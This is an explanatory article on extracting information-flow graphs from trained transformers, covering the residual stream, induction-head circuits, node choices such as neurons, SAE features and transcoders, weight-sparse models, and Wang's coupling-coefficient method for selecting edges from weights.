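# Extracting information-flow graphs from trained neural networks

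## What it means for one part of a network to read from another

An information-flow graph is a map of a trained neural network. Each node stands for a part of the network, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second part receives some of the first part's output. The network's weights, millions or billions of unlabeled numbers adjusted during training, determine everything it does. Researchers draw these graphs because nobody can read the weights and learn, for example, how a language model carries a name from the start of a sentence to the end. The graphs are one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how networks do what they do.

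Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Studies often use GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019 that is small enough to analyze in detail.

### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. In GPT-2 small, that vector has 768 entries. It starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text, and each layer then modifies it in turn. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by a block of neurons called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP). After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

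What matters for the graph is that the layers modify the vector only by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the bookkeeping out. At any token position, before any given layer,

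stream = token embedding + position embedding + the sum of everything that earlier heads and neurons wrote there.

This holds exactly, and it explains why any earlier unit can reach any later one. A head in the second layer adds its vector to the sum, and the vector stays there unless another unit writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. Otherwise, when a neuron in the eleventh layer multiplies its weights against the stream, the head's vector is still one of the terms, and the eight layers in between don't need to pass it along.

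A neuron interacts with the stream through two vectors, a read vector and a write vector. It takes the dot product of its read vector with the stream (multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results), applies a fixed nonlinear function to that number, and adds its write vector, scaled by the function's output, to the stream. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. All of this happens at a single token position.

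Attention heads move information between positions. A head reads the stream through three matrices. One produces a query at the current position, and the other two produce a key and a value at the current position and every one before it. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score. The head converts these scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to average the values. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, maps this average to what the head writes into the stream at the current position. An earlier unit can influence the head through the query or a key, which changes where the head takes information from, or through a value, which changes what information it takes.

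Because reading and writing are both linear, one can multiply the write weights of an early unit by the read weights of a late one and get the direct connection between them, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight. For two neurons it is a single number, the dot product of one's write vector with the other's read vector. (Transformers also rescale the stream before each read, a step called layer normalization. Up to a factor that varies with the input, it folds into the read weights.)

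Each unit has a read graph, made up of the units it takes input from, and a write graph, made up of the units its output reaches. For a head in the sixth layer of GPT-2 small, the architecture allows a read graph of 60 earlier heads, five earlier MLPs and the embeddings. Its write graph can include 72 later heads, seven MLPs (including the one in its own layer) and the unembedding. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they cannot read from each other.

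### Three meanings of an edge

Those are the neighbours a unit could have. Whether it has them depends on how we define an edge, and a small example shows how the definitions differ. Suppose the stream has only two dimensions. Neuron A writes along (1, 0). Neuron C, in a later layer, reads along (0.8, 0.6) and has a ReLU. The dot product of the two vectors is 0.8, so each unit of activity in A adds 0.8 to C's input. This number depends only on the weights, so it is the same for any text the network processes.

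On an input where A's activity is 2, A writes (2, 0) and contributes 1.6 to C. On an input where A's activity is 0, it contributes nothing, even though the weights are the same. If a third unit, B, contributes −3 to C (by writing (0, −5), for example), then with A at 2, C's input is 1.6 − 3 = −1.4, which the ReLU turns into 0. Removing A lowers C's input to −3, but its output is still 0.

| A's activity | B's contribution to C | Edge in the weights | A's contribution to C | C's output | C's output without A |
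|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

"C reads from A" may mean that the weights allow information to flow from A to C, that A contributed to C on this input, or that the result would have been different without A. In the bottom row, the first two are true and the third is false. Different methods measure different columns of this table, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between published graphs.

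The first distinction predates the work on transformers. In *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, Gebhart and Schrater (2017) studied a network that classifies handwritten digits. They contrasted a static graph, whose weights define the potential for information to flow, with the flow that a particular input produces, where an edge's strength is its weight times the activity of the sending neuron. They chose the second because they wanted to compare ordinary images with images altered to fool the network, and the static graph is identical for both. Wang instead maps the connections that a transformer's weights allow, without measuring the flow on any particular text.

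Neither kind of graph shows whether one part of a network needs another. To test that, someone has to intervene by removing a unit or an edge, running the network again and seeing what changes. The result also depends on where the change is measured. In the top row of the table, C needs A, but if nothing downstream reads C, the network's output does not need A.

### A first real graph: induction

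The best-known graph inside a transformer has two attention heads and one edge between them. These heads help the model continue repeated text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, a language model will tend to continue with "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the rule as completing [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever A and B are, so the model doesn't need a stored table of word pairs.

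1. At the position of the first "sat", a previous-token head attends one position back, to "cat", and writes into the stream at "sat" a vector that amounts to "the token before this one was *cat*".
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer, the induction head, forms a query from "cat". Its key at the position of "sat" picks up the vector that the previous-token head left there. Query and key match, so the induction head attends to "sat".
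3. Through its value and output matrices the induction head copies "sat" into the stream at the current position, which raises the logit of "sat" as the next token.

The edge therefore enters the induction head through its key. This is also why the mechanism needs two layers. A head on its own computes each attention score from only the two tokens concerned, so it can't favor "sat" because of the word before it. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that every key could mix in the key from the previous position. With this change, one-layer models learned to predict better from earlier context, an ability they otherwise barely acquire.

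All three meanings of an edge apply to induction heads. In the weights of GPT-2 small, Wang found that one previous-token head, L4H11, has the highest key-side composition score with every induction head. This score measures how well one head's write directions line up with another's read directions. Whether an induction head uses the edge depends on the text. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token and does almost nothing. To test whether models need induction heads, Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from small models without MLPs and found that nearly all of the models' gain from earlier context came from the induction heads. For large models, they had only correlational evidence that these heads account for most of that gain.

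Even this small graph was incomplete when first published. Elhage and colleagues' original diagram of a two-layer model showed only one first-layer head feeding the induction heads, because a bug in their matrix library had filtered out other connections. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Two tasks, and heads that stand in for others

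Whether a part of a model is needed depends on the output in question, so researchers choose a task before they remove parts. Two tasks recur throughout this literature. In indirect object identification, or IOI, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. In the greater-than task, it has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number greater than 32.

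*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name-prediction task and found that GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduced the year-prediction task. On average, the model gave years later than the one in the prompt 82 percentage points more probability than the other years. Both papers looked for a circuit, a small subgraph that accounts for the model's behaviour.

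A removal test measures an altered network, whose graph can differ from the original's. In the IOI work, Wang and colleagues found that some heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output only after the heads that normally do so are disabled. They call these backup heads. Disabling a regular head understates how much it was doing, because a backup head makes up for part of the damage. The backup head, in turn, appears to do nothing in the intact model.

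### Why the full graph is unreadable

One problem with drawing every edge instead of choosing is that there are so many. With heads and whole MLPs as nodes, GPT-2 small has 156 nodes besides its input and output, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 edges. Of these, 28,512 run between heads, since each pair of heads in different layers has a query, a key and a value edge. With single neurons as nodes as well, Wang counts about 630 million candidate pairs. Newer models have even more nodes. The five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which have roughly two to four billion parameters, have between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes are heads and MLPs, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they are neurons. None of these counts treats token positions separately. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues,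 2025) does, because an edge that matters at one word may not matter at the next, and the graph then grows with the length of the text.

Size matters more because most of the edges are nonzero. A likely reason is superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions to hold them. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", and a network typically represents it as a direction in a space of activity. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When every feature was usually present, the networks represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time,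 they represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

This arrangement causes interference. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a unit that reads along one feature's direction also picks up about 0.31 of the neighbouring feature's activation. The network can still work well as long as the two features seldom occur together and a nonlinearity such as the ReLU filters out the small stray signals. But the weights still show an edge of 0.31 from the neighbouring feature to that unit, and a person reading the graph can't tell from the number alone that the edge is noise.

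The toy-model paper leaves unclear how far its result carries over to real models, but real models do face pressure on the stream's dimensions. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one.

Superposition is also the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and so make poor nodes. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that features at right angles also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neurons' axes. They therefore define superposition without reference to neurons, requiring that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder of a stated type can still recover each feature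 to a stated accuracy.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, and counted each remaining weight as an edge. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. At the same accuracy on simple tasks, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. One circuit decides whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. Its four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, but the task uses only nine of them, so even a sparse model has many more edges than one behaviour needs. Such models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models, so for the models people actually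 use, edges have to be removed after training.

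## Choosing the units that become nodes

How many edges there are to remove depends on what counts as a node. Researchers mostly choose among four kinds of unit.

| Unit | Number in GPT-2 small | Extra training | What a node leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 156 | None | Which neurons inside an MLP matter |
| Token representations | One per token per layer (180 for a 15-token text) | None | What information the vector holds |
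| Single neurons | 36,864 in the MLPs | None | Which of its meanings a neuron has on this input |
| Learned features | Up to the person training them, often several times the number of neurons | A second network for each layer | Whatever the features fail to reconstruct |

### Heads, MLPs and token representations

Heads and MLPs are the easiest nodes to use because the architecture already separates them. But each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and if a task needs any of them, the whole MLP stays in the graph. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on three tasks: IOI, greater-than, and picking "he" or "she" to match a name. Two earlier methods, which remove edges between heads and MLPs, kept all 12 MLPs on every task, so their graphs don't show which neurons each task needs.

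Haider and colleagues instead learned a switch for every MLP, head and neuron at once. A unit whose switch is off takes its activity from an altered prompt, such as one with a different year. On the greater-than task, their circuit kept six MLPs and fewer than a fifth of the neurons inside them, and it answered correctly 99.2% of the time. On IOI, the circuit kept six MLPs and about half of their neurons, with 95.8% accuracy. However, the IOI circuit matched the full model's output probabilities less closely than the best earlier circuit did. Its KL divergence from the full model, which would be 0 if the two distributions were identical, was 0.47, compared with 0.17 for the earlier circuit.

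Giving each head and MLP a separate node at every token position makes the nodes more specific without dividing the heads or MLPs into smaller parts. For IOI prompts, Haklay and colleagues count about 590,000 edges in the resulting graph for GPT-2 small and about 26 million for Llama 3 8B.

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) instead uses token representations, the vectors at each token position, as nodes and the computations between them as edges. Such a graph can show that information from "Mary" reached the last word of the prompt and which attention head moved it. But each node is an entire 768-entry vector, so the graph can't show whether the head moved the name itself or something else, such as the fact that the name had occurred only once.

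### Learned features

Single neurons are finer than either of these, but many are polysemantic, and a polysemantic neuron joins unrelated paths in a graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that when Google's Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer become active, and none of them represents only red.

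The usual remedy is to train a second network, often called a dictionary, that expresses a layer's activity in terms of more specific features. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It approximates an activity vector x as a sum of fixed directions v, one per feature:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Here b is a constant vector, and the f's are the features' activations. Training pushes most of these activations to zero on any given input. The features become the nodes.

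Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, made the early case for using SAE features as nodes. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. The task was subject–verb agreement, for instance preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. People also rated the features easier to interpret than the neurons.

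The weak point is the error term, which accounted for 1–15% of the variance in activity in those SAEs. Marks and colleagues included it in the graph as separate nodes. When they removed the error nodes for the residual stream, performance collapsed, so some of what the graph explains passes through nodes that nobody can interpret. The circuits small enough to read were also less complete. The one for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like do/does" had 86 nodes and reproduced 21% of the model's performance.

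SAE features also make awkward nodes when an MLP lies between them. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that each feature typically combines many neurons, each of which applies its own nonlinear function. An edge from a feature before the MLP to one after it passes through all of these neurons, and its strength changes with the input. The paper instead uses transcoders, which learn to predict the MLP's output from its input. Each transcoder feature has one read direction and one write direction, as a neuron does, so the edge between two features is again a dot product, scaled by the first feature's activation.

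A transcoder isn't necessarily less accurate than an SAE. In an image generator, *DifFRACT* (2026) found that transcoders did about as well as SAEs or slightly better at the same sparsity. But neither method is guaranteed to find the network's real units. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this on a small language model whose units they knew, because they had built it so that only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP could be active at a time. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 features, of which eight could be active at a time. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's write vector and the closest learned write vector was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE, where 1 would be a perfect match.

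Transcoders replace only the MLPs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool that adds learned attention features as a separate type of node. Other methods split the weight matrices into learned pieces and use those as nodes.

### Whether plain neurons are good enough

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 459,000 MLP neurons, and found that neuron circuits were not many times larger than feature circuits. A gap that large would justify the extra training that features require.

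They used the same agreement benchmark, which has four kinds of sentence. The verb may follow a plain subject ("The parents" → "are"), sit inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers" → "like"), come after one ("The athlete that the managers like" → "does") or come after a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars" → "have"). For each kind, they scored every unit on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs. During the test, every unit outside the circuit had its average activity. The measure was

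faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing),

where each term is the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, and "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. If the full model favors the right form by 4 logits, the circuit by 3 and the fully ablated model by 0, faithfulness is 0.75. They also ran the reverse test, in which they ablated the circuit and left the rest alone. A complete circuit should then leave a score of 0.

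One of the two changes that closed the gap was a different definition of "neuron". Marks and colleagues used the word for any single coordinate of an activity vector, including coordinates of an MLP's output. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which is a reason to expect individual neurons to mean something. The output matrix then mixes all the neurons into every coordinate of the residual stream, so this reason doesn't apply to the output coordinates. Arora and colleagues used the neurons before this mixing and got circuits about 100 times smaller than with output coordinates.

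Arora and colleagues also changed how they scored units. They replaced integrated gradients, which averages a gradient over several steps between two inputs, with RelP, which needs only one backward pass through a simplified version of the model that holds attention patterns and some other nonlinear parts fixed. With both changes, a circuit of about 200 neurons got near-perfect scores on both tests, and SAE circuits were no smaller. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in two Gemma 2 models.

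This is strong evidence that a short list of neurons can carry a simple behaviour, but a graph also needs edges. When Arora and colleagues pruned edges among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness, far too many to read. Because RelP holds attention patterns fixed, it also misses influence through queries and keys, which is how the edge into an induction head works.

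Arora and colleagues had more success with a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons. From these, they picked 23 by hand that had especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Turning down the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. However, they concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

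Besides circuit size, the argument for dictionaries was that their features are easier to interpret than neurons. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many features are close copies of neurons. They examined 13 public transcoders and counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both closely matched those of one neuron. In graphs built from these transcoders, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers, with one exception.

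The remaining features were much less stable. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With a million features each, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and these accounted for 14% of feature activations. The layer itself has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 if positive and negative activity count separately. So someone who retrains the dictionary can get a graph with mostly different nodes, although the model hasn't changed. (This test used one type of transcoder. In another type, a substantial number of features recurred without matching a neuron.)

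Dictionaries still do better at narrow patterns that no neuron represents. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder feature contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the best-matching neuron almost never did. In the "red" example, features that mixed two to four neurons did isolate the color. Neurons are as interpretable as features only when they are strongly active, because their weaker activity mixes more meanings. Neuron features are also much rarer in early layers.

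Plain neurons therefore look like the better default for a model's later layers. They need no training, have no error term and are the same every time. A dictionary is worth training when the graph needs units more specific than neurons, and its most trustworthy nodes are those that reappear when it is retrained.

### Networks built to be read

Another option is to train a network whose own units are good nodes. In the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, a node is a single neuron, a channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a coordinate of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes it. Each nonzero weight is an edge. The simplest MLP circuit has three nodes and two edges: one neuron reads one coordinate and writes to one.

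Training begins with a dense network. After each update, the procedure sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and the number it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training. It also limits activations so that about one in four is nonzero at each kind of node. With so few weights left, each neuron connects to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many of them.

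The 16-fold difference in circuit size was measured on 20 simple Python tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of nodes that reached a given accuracy with all other nodes fixed at their average activity. They did the same in the ordinary model and compared the number of edges.

The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to follow completely. Its nine edges connect 12 nodes:

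1. At the opening quotation mark, the first MLP writes two signals into the stream. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key. Its query at the end of the string is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second signal as its value and copies it to the end of the string, where it raises the logit of the matching mark.

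Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict a mistake by the full model. The model determines whether a Python list should end in one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. They reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, and the full model did start to close long nested lists with a single bracket. The main channels in this circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the quotation circuit. Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

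Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its predictions and its circuits, but the team had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge.

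Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", maps that translate activity between the models at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used the bridges to carry the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. They call these results preliminary.

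A graph with few edges can still have edges that are hard to understand. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short rule for when a given MLP weight matters. They removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to restore at least three quarters of the weight's effect, and the opposite rule could restore at most a quarter. Rules passed reliably on new text for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse model and 0.4% of those sampled from Pythia-70M. The sparse model did much better, but most of its edges still lack a simple explanation.

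The search used to find circuits can also assemble one for something the model doesn't do. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple English stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that follows a nonsense rule: write "is" if the name in the sentence is male and "when" if it is female. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed the rule with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version with "he" and "she". Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average, and notes that this may have made the circuits less faithful.

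Limiting the number of active neurons is a milder constraint than limiting the weights. Korznikov and colleagues built a model with eight active neurons per MLP. For 14 of 15 predictions, at most 50 neurons were needed to reach 95% of the full model's probability for the next word, and the median was 12. The model needed MLPs eight times as wide to predict text as well as an ordinary model. This has only been shown in a five-layer model of children's stories.

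### Modules with explicit reading weights

ThalNet, from *Learning Hierarchical Information Flow with Recurrent Neural Modules* (Hafner, Irpan and colleagues, 2017), is an older design that makes the read graph a visible part of the network. It consists of a few modules that all run at every time step. Each module puts its output in its own section of a shared vector, and at the next step every module reads the whole vector through its own matrix of reading weights. Because the outputs are kept separate, rather than summed as in a residual stream, the position of a large reading weight shows which module it reads from.

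Hafner and colleagues tried four reading schemes, two of which depend on the input:

| Scheme | Where the reading weights come from | Depends on the input? | What the weights looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | A learned matrix | No | Noisy and hard to interpret |
| Weight normalization | A learned matrix, rescaled so that raising one weight lowers the others | No | Clear blocks, one for each module read |
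| Fast softmax | The module's current features, with weights that sum to one | Yes | Similar blocks, with fewer large weights |
| Fast Gaussian | The module's current features, which set the center and width of a bell curve over the shared vector | Yes | No clear structure |

They trained four-module networks on Wikipedia text and drew the graphs by hand, with an arrow wherever a block of weights was large. The output module typically read directly from the input module, but the graphs also contained longer paths and feedback loops. Different random starts led to similar patterns. A larger version predicted text slightly better than a standard recurrent network with more parameters, but it took about eight days to train, compared with three for the standard network, or six when that network also ran two steps per character. Its nodes are whole modules with hundreds of units each, so the graph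 is as coarse as one whose nodes are MLPs.

The two input-independent schemes give the same connections for any text, so one drawing is enough. With fast softmax, Hafner and colleagues saw some reading weights stay constant through a sequence while others changed at every step, so a drawing shows the connections at only one step.

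## Building the graph from the weights alone

All units in a transformer write into the same residual stream, so a unit's read weights alone don't show which units it reads from, as the reading weights in ThalNet do. To find its sources, one has to calculate its virtual weights, which are the products of its read weights with the write weights of every earlier unit. This can be done without any text and without running the model, and it includes connections that a chosen set of prompts would miss. But nearly all the products are nonzero, so the method also needs a way to determine which ones are large enough to matter.

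### One score for heads and neurons

The virtual weight between two neurons is the dot product of one's write vector and the other's read vector, so its size depends on the vectors' lengths, which are partly arbitrary. In a network with ReLUs and no bias terms, doubling a neuron's read vector and halving its write vector does not change its behaviour. Dividing the dot product by both lengths removes this ambiguity and gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

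Heads read and write through matrices. The composition scores of Elhage and colleagues divide the size of the product of two matrices by the sizes of the matrices themselves. Wang applies the same formula to every kind of pair and calls the result the coupling coefficient:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here W is the writer's write matrix, R is the reader's read matrix, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is between 0 and 1, and for two neurons it is the absolute value of the cosine.

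A head has one write matrix, W_OV, which combines its value and output matrices. If the head attends fully to a position where the stream is u, it writes W_OV u. A second matrix, W_QK, combines its query and key matrices. The attention score between the current position, with stream x, and an earlier one, with stream y, is xᵀ W_QK y, up to a constant. Suppose that a head in an earlier layer has added W_OV u to y. This changes the score by xᵀ (W_QK W_OV) u, so the product W_QK W_OV determines how the earlier head can act through the key. Similar reasoning gives the other two channels:

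| Channel | R (from the later head) | W (from the earlier head) | What the earlier head can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | W_QK | W_OV | Which positions match the query |
| Query | W_QK, transposed | W_OV | What the later head looks for |
| Value | W_OV | W_OV | What the later head copies |

The key channel uses W_QK instead of the key matrix alone because a key direction that no query matches has no effect on attention.

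To see what C measures, it helps to split each matrix into perpendicular directions, each with its own strength (its singular value). Let p_k be the share of the reader's total squared strength in its direction k, let q_l be the same share for the writer's direction l, and let θ_kl be the angle between the two. Then

C² = Σ p_k q_l cos² θ_kl.

C² is therefore a weighted average of squared cosines. If a reader has 90% of its squared strength in one direction and 10% in another, and a writer writes only along the weaker one, C² is 0.1 even though the writer matches that direction perfectly.

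The formula also gives low scores to broad connections. A head in GPT-2 small reads and writes in at most 64 dimensions. If one head wrote along 64 directions and another read the same 64, all with equal strength, the second head could receive everything the first one wrote, but C² would be 1/64, compared with 1 for two perfectly matched neurons.

A score can ignore how strong each direction is. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare only the subspaces in which two heads read and write, so a weak direction counts as much as a strong one. A message between heads may also need very few directions, while a score for the whole matrices averages over all the others too. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied known connections in GPT-2, including one from head L7H9 to L9H9,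 which copies the right name in the IOI task. They found the signals for one query and one value connection in subspaces of only one or two dimensions, but didn't find such a subspace for the key connection they tried.

### How much alignment to expect by chance

Two random directions in a space of d dimensions are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. The squared cosines between a direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so on average each is 1/d. Rotating the writer at random gives every squared cosine in the formula for C² this average. The shares add up to 1, so C² also averages 1/d for any two units, whatever their strengths.

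In GPT-2 small, d is 768. If a neuron's write vector has a cosine of 0.5 with a later neuron's read vector, C² is 0.25, which is 192 times the chance level of 1/768, or about 0.0013. The cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036, so 0.5 is almost 14 standard deviations from zero. Wang compared the roughly 623 million pairs of neurons in different layers with this chance distribution:

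| Absolute cosine of at least | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 78,861 |
| 0.30 | about 10⁻⁸ | 26,100 |
| 0.50 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 2,066 |

Wang calls the 2,066 pairs in the last row "wires". They are a tiny minority, and most pairs of neurons follow the chance distribution closely. The wires do seem to be in use, because on ordinary text the activities of two wired neurons had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This doesn't prove that one neuron drives the other, since both may respond to the same earlier signal.

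Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, compared neurons' read and write vectors in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J, expecting each write vector to match read vectors in the next few layers. For most layers, the best matches were in the same layer, and often a neuron's write vector matched its own read vector. Neurons in the same layer can't pass information to each other, because they all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it.

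Some neurons strengthen the signal they read, and others write its opposite, which changes what later layers can read. Kearney calls the first kind preserve neurons and the second kind erase neurons. In a few examples from one layer of GPT-2 Medium, removing an erase neuron made the signal after the layer track the original signal much more closely. Wang's map includes only pairs of neurons in different layers, so it can show an edge that an erase neuron in between has largely cancelled.

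### Most pairs of heads are far from chance

For pairs of heads, how far C² spreads around its chance value of 1/d depends on how each head divides its strength among its directions. Wang derives this spread exactly and uses it to convert each score into z, the number of standard deviations above or below chance. Wang calls a pair super-coupled if z is 2 or more, which means the later head reads from directions unusually close to those the earlier head writes to. Pairs with z of −2 or less are called avoidant, because their read and write directions are closer to perpendicular than random directions would be.

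| Model | Channel | Super-coupled | Avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Key | 55% | 34% |
| GPT-2 small | Query | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-2 small | Value | 25% | 65% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Key | 84% | 4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Query | 50% | 10% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Value | 31% | 50% |

Wang mapped seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. In each, 70–89% of head pairs were at least two standard deviations from chance, averaged over the three channels. In models with random weights, only 2–3% of pairs were that far from chance on either side, so the pattern comes from training.

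Super-coupling develops before avoidance. After 1,000 training steps, 61% of Pythia-160m's key connections were super-coupled and none were avoidant. By the end of training, 27% were avoidant. In the value channel, the avoidant share rose from 7% to 63% over the same period. Avoidance might reduce interference between units that have no useful information to exchange, but Wang leaves open why it is so common in the value channel.

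Grouping the scores for GPT-2 small by layer shows that heads and neurons in every layer read the token embedding more than chance predicts. The positional embedding couples mainly to heads in the second and third layers, and its coupling to almost all the other heads is weaker than chance predicts. Heads in the first layer also tend to couple more weakly than chance predicts to heads in the next seven layers, but they couple strongly to heads in the last two layers and to the unembedding. A graph that connected only neighbouring layers would omit these long-range connections.

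### Choosing which edges to draw

If every super-coupled pair became an edge, nearly half of all candidate edges between heads would end up in the graph. The chance distribution is the wrong standard for this purpose, because trained heads are so unlike randomly rotated ones. Wang instead compares each pair with other trained pairs of the same kind:

1. Sort the candidate edges into groups by channel and by the number of layers between writer and reader. GPT-2 small has three channels and 11 possible distances, which makes 33 groups.
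2. In each group, use the median of C as the typical score, and estimate the spread from the typical distance to that median.
3. Fit a bell curve with this center and spread, and calculate how likely it is to produce a score at least as high as each pair's. This is the pair's p-value.
4. In each channel, keep as many of the lowest p-values as possible while the expected share of false entries stays at or below 5%.

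The last step is false-discovery control. Each channel in GPT-2 small has 9,504 candidate pairs. With a cutoff at p = 0.0018, the bell curve alone would put about 17 of them past it. If 350 pairs pass, 17 is about 5% of the list, and the cutoff is acceptable. If only 100 pass, the cutoff has to be stricter.

This procedure keeps 1,051 of the 28,512 candidate edges between heads. Replacing the medians with ordinary means and standard deviations removes 61% of these edges, because the strongest pairs inflate the estimated spread of their own group.

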